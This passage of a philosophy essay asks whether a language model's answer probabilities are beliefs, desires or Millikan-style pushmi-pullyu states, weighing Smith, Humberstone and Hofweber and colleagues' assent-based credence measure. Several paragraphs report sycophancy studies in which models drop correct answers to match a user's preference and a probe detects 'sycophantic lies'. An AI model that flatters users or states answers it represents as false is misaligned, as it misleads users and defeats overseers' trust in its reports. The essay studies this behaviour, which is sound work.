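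In 1987, Michael Smith explained the difference between belief and desire in terms of dispositions, meaning what a state tends to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes her to make p true. One difficulty is that beliefs can survive contrary appearances. Someone who knows about a visual illusion still believes that two lines are the same length, even though one looks longer. If "perceives" instead means "comes to believe", the explanation of belief is circular.

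Lloyd Humberstone's 1992 refinement appeals to background intentions. Someone who believes p intends not to believe it if it is false, while someone who desires p intends that p come true, given that she desires it. This explains why a false belief is a failure in a way that an unsatisfied desire isn't. However, the account requires an agent to have intentions about its own attitudes. It is doubtful that animals have such intentions, and nothing in a language model's token probabilities shows that the model has them.

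### What corrects a tuned probability

Suppose a tuned model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 on questions where yes is right 70% of the time. As in the forced yes-or-no case, a reward for correctness alone, with no KL penalty, would push this probability further up instead of down toward 0.7. Training would lower it only if yes were right less than half the time. If raters preferred a reassuring "Yes" whether or not it was true, training might not lower it even then.

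Training corrects a tuned probability when it doesn't lead to reward, and corrects a mismatch with the world only to the extent that the reward depends on the world. This kind of correction doesn't give the probability a desire's direction of fit either, because training changes the model, whereas a desire is supposed to lead to changes in the world.

When the model generates text, however, the probability works like a shopping list. A probability of 0.98 for "Yes" causes the sampling program to write "Yes" 98% of the time. If the program wrote it only half the time, we would look for a bug in the program. When we use a model to predict text that someone else has written, its probabilities are more like the detective's record, and we count a mismatch against the model. We can use the same pretrained model for both purposes without changing its weights, so the direction of fit depends partly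 on how people use the probabilities.

Both uses concern which text comes next, so they leave open whether the number is a belief about the answer to the question. A response to the prompt is stronger evidence of such a belief than a correction made in training. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that fine-tuning or editing a model changes it from outside and isn't the model's own rational response. Such a change doesn't show that the model responds to evidence. To apply Smith's test, we should keep the weights fixed and add evidence to the prompt.

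Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms of belief revision apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive the world. This may be too strict, since they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a fact stated in a prompt seems similar.

Most tuned models in Laubrock's test changed their answers a great deal when told what share of the texts an AI had written. By Smith's test, this seems to favour belief, but some desires respond to evidence too. A person who wants an umbrella because she expects rain may stop wanting it when the forecast improves. Evidence that "Yes" is false makes that answer less likely to earn a reward, so a model that tracked only the reward would also lower the probability of "Yes".

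Sycophancy is a better test because a user who says which answer they prefer may change what will please them without changing the correct answer to a science question. Ying and colleagues found that models sometimes abandoned their original answer when a user did this. The user had also claimed to be an expert, which is some evidence about the answer, so a cleaner test would leave that claim out. If models still switched to the user's preferred answer, something other than the truth would be influencing them.

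### Besires and pushmi-pullyu representations

Some philosophers accept that belief and desire have different directions of fit but think one state can have both directions. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires" in 1986. Lewis argued against besires too, because, Hájek and Pettit report, he saw no real difference between desires necessarily connected to beliefs and states "being at once beliefs and desires".

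Under Smith's account, a besire is impossible only if the belief and the desire concern the same proposition, because it would then have to disappear and persist in the same situation. A besire could instead be both a belief that helping is good and a desire to help. Seeing that nobody is helping would then leave the belief in place and move the person to act.

The usual objection is that a person can always have either the belief or the desire without the other. A person with depression may still believe that it would be good to call a friend but feel no desire to do so. If the belief can survive without the desire, they seem to be two states. A defender could answer that the person no longer has quite the same belief. Williams credits Andrew McGonigal with a similar suggestion, that people who lack the motivation use the word "good" to express a different concept. This protects the theory,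 but unless we can detect the change of concept by something other than the missing motivation, no case could count against the theory.

The objection also doesn't show that rational people can have the belief without the desire. Bradley and Stefánsson interpret Lewis's equation as a requirement of rationality, which a depressed person may fail to meet. They quote Smith, a defender of Hume, who accepts that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. A Humean denies only that they are the same state.

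We can look for the same separation inside a language model. In the 70B chat model that Ying and colleagues tested, a probe could detect sycophantic lies almost perfectly. The network therefore had information that its answer was false while its output probabilities favoured that answer. This doesn't make the information a belief, but it does show that a network's tendency to give an answer can differ from what it represents about that answer.

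In 1995, Ruth Millikan described a simpler kind of double state, which she called a pushmi-pullyu representation after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. One example is the call a hen makes to bring her chicks when she finds food. The call both represents where the food is and directs the chicks to come and eat, without combining a separate belief and desire. Millikan thinks these representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because an animal with separate beliefs and desires must also be able to combine them in order to act.

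This describes a tuned answer probability better than "besire" does, and it doesn't require any belief about what is good. The probability varies with facts in the prompt and determines what the model writes, and training shaped both connections together. We can't divide the probability into a part that describes and a part that directs, just as we can't tell from the hen's call how sure she is about the food and how much she wants the chicks to eat.

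But a state can easily have this double role. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on the heating. One such state is enough for a device with a single function. When the same information serves many purposes, it helps to store it separately from any one goal. A language model might use the same fact to answer a question, bluff in a game or state odds. Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred degree of belief predicted many of a model's decisions about the same case, which suggests that capable models may store information in something like this way. The output probability could then be a pushmi-pullyu representation even if other states in the network are closer to pure beliefs. This arrangement would also avoid the objection by Yon and colleagues that a single state can't record both how things are and how they should be.

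### Reading credence from assent

Hofweber and colleagues are more willing to treat outputs as beliefs. They assume that a model's internal states can represent the world, and they distinguish beliefs from other such states by what happens when they are false. A false belief is defective, they argue, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't.

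Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pretrained model generally has no beliefs by this standard. The function of its internal states is to help predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might serve that function well. If raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, the states can acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters may instead be rewarding answers that match their own beliefs. They also suggest that training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting a model to the world through a camera, could have the same effect as rewarding truthful answers.

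They propose measuring the strength of these beliefs with the Minimal Assent Connection, which uses the probabilities of replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" Like the calculation in the *Fight Club* example, it divides the total probability of affirmative replies by the total probability of affirmative and negative replies.

If 0.60 of the probability goes to assent, 0.15 to dissent and the rest to replies such as "As an AI, I can't comment", the credence is 0.8. The formula avoids the problem of the two good answers because we can ask separately whether 5 is a good answer and whether 7 is, and the model can give "Yes" a probability near 1 both times.

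The formula still fails when a model must answer yes or no. A model that has a credence of 0.7 and is rewarded for being right should always say "Yes", so the formula would report a credence of 1. The formula fits pretrained models best, because their probabilities are often well calibrated, but according to Hofweber and colleagues these models generally have no beliefs. Tuned models may have beliefs but are often badly calibrated.

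They also argue that a model trained to be truthful should have credences that obey the laws of probability, because for any set of credences that breaks those laws, some other set is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. They measure this distance with the Brier score, which favours a credence of 0.7 in a claim that is true 70% of the time. But a reward for correct answers favours the policy whose measured credence is 1, so it can encourage true answers without encouraging accurate probabilities.

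The difference can even look like incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a model's credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If we ask separately whether each candidate will win, a model rewarded for correct answers should say "No" all three times, since each candidate is more likely to lose than to win. The formula then gives each candidate a credence of 0, though one of them must win. A tester might conclude that the model was irrational, even though its credences were coherent and it gave the best answer to each question.

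Hofweber and colleagues give another reason why inconsistent answers are hard to interpret, which is that a model trained on contradictory text may be reproducing its data faithfully. To separate this explanation from others, they have been training models from scratch on partly synthetic text whose consistency they can control. They report that the models' probabilities appear to follow how inconsistent the data is, but that current methods for editing models' beliefs fall far short of Bayesian updating.

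They say their formula covers only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers. The formula can't be used on a model that has learned to lie. A sycophantic model poses the same problem, since its answer may differ from whatever represents the truth elsewhere in the network.

Keeling and Street object that this formula ignores replies such as "probably". This objection can be serious, because those replies may contain most of the evidence. Suppose one model replies "Probably" with probability 0.80, "Yes" with 0.15 and "No" with 0.05. Another gives the same probabilities to "Yes" and "No" but replies "Probably not" with probability 0.80. The formula gives both models a credence of 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such phrases deliberately so they can ask separately whether a model's hedging matches its credence. That question is reasonable, but answering it requires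 a measure of credence that still works when most replies are hedged.

Sampling many answers doesn't settle the matter either. A common setting restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, and a strict enough limit makes almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street suggest removing the limit, but they argue that even then nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reveal its credences.

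They think it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They point out that even if a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the states it reads could still be desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth. Rewarding truthful answers could produce this correlation by teaching a model to want to affirm true statements more than false ones. Hofweber and colleagues think the same training can turn a model's states into beliefs, so we can't tell whether a model has beliefs or desires just from knowing that it was rewarded for truthfulness.
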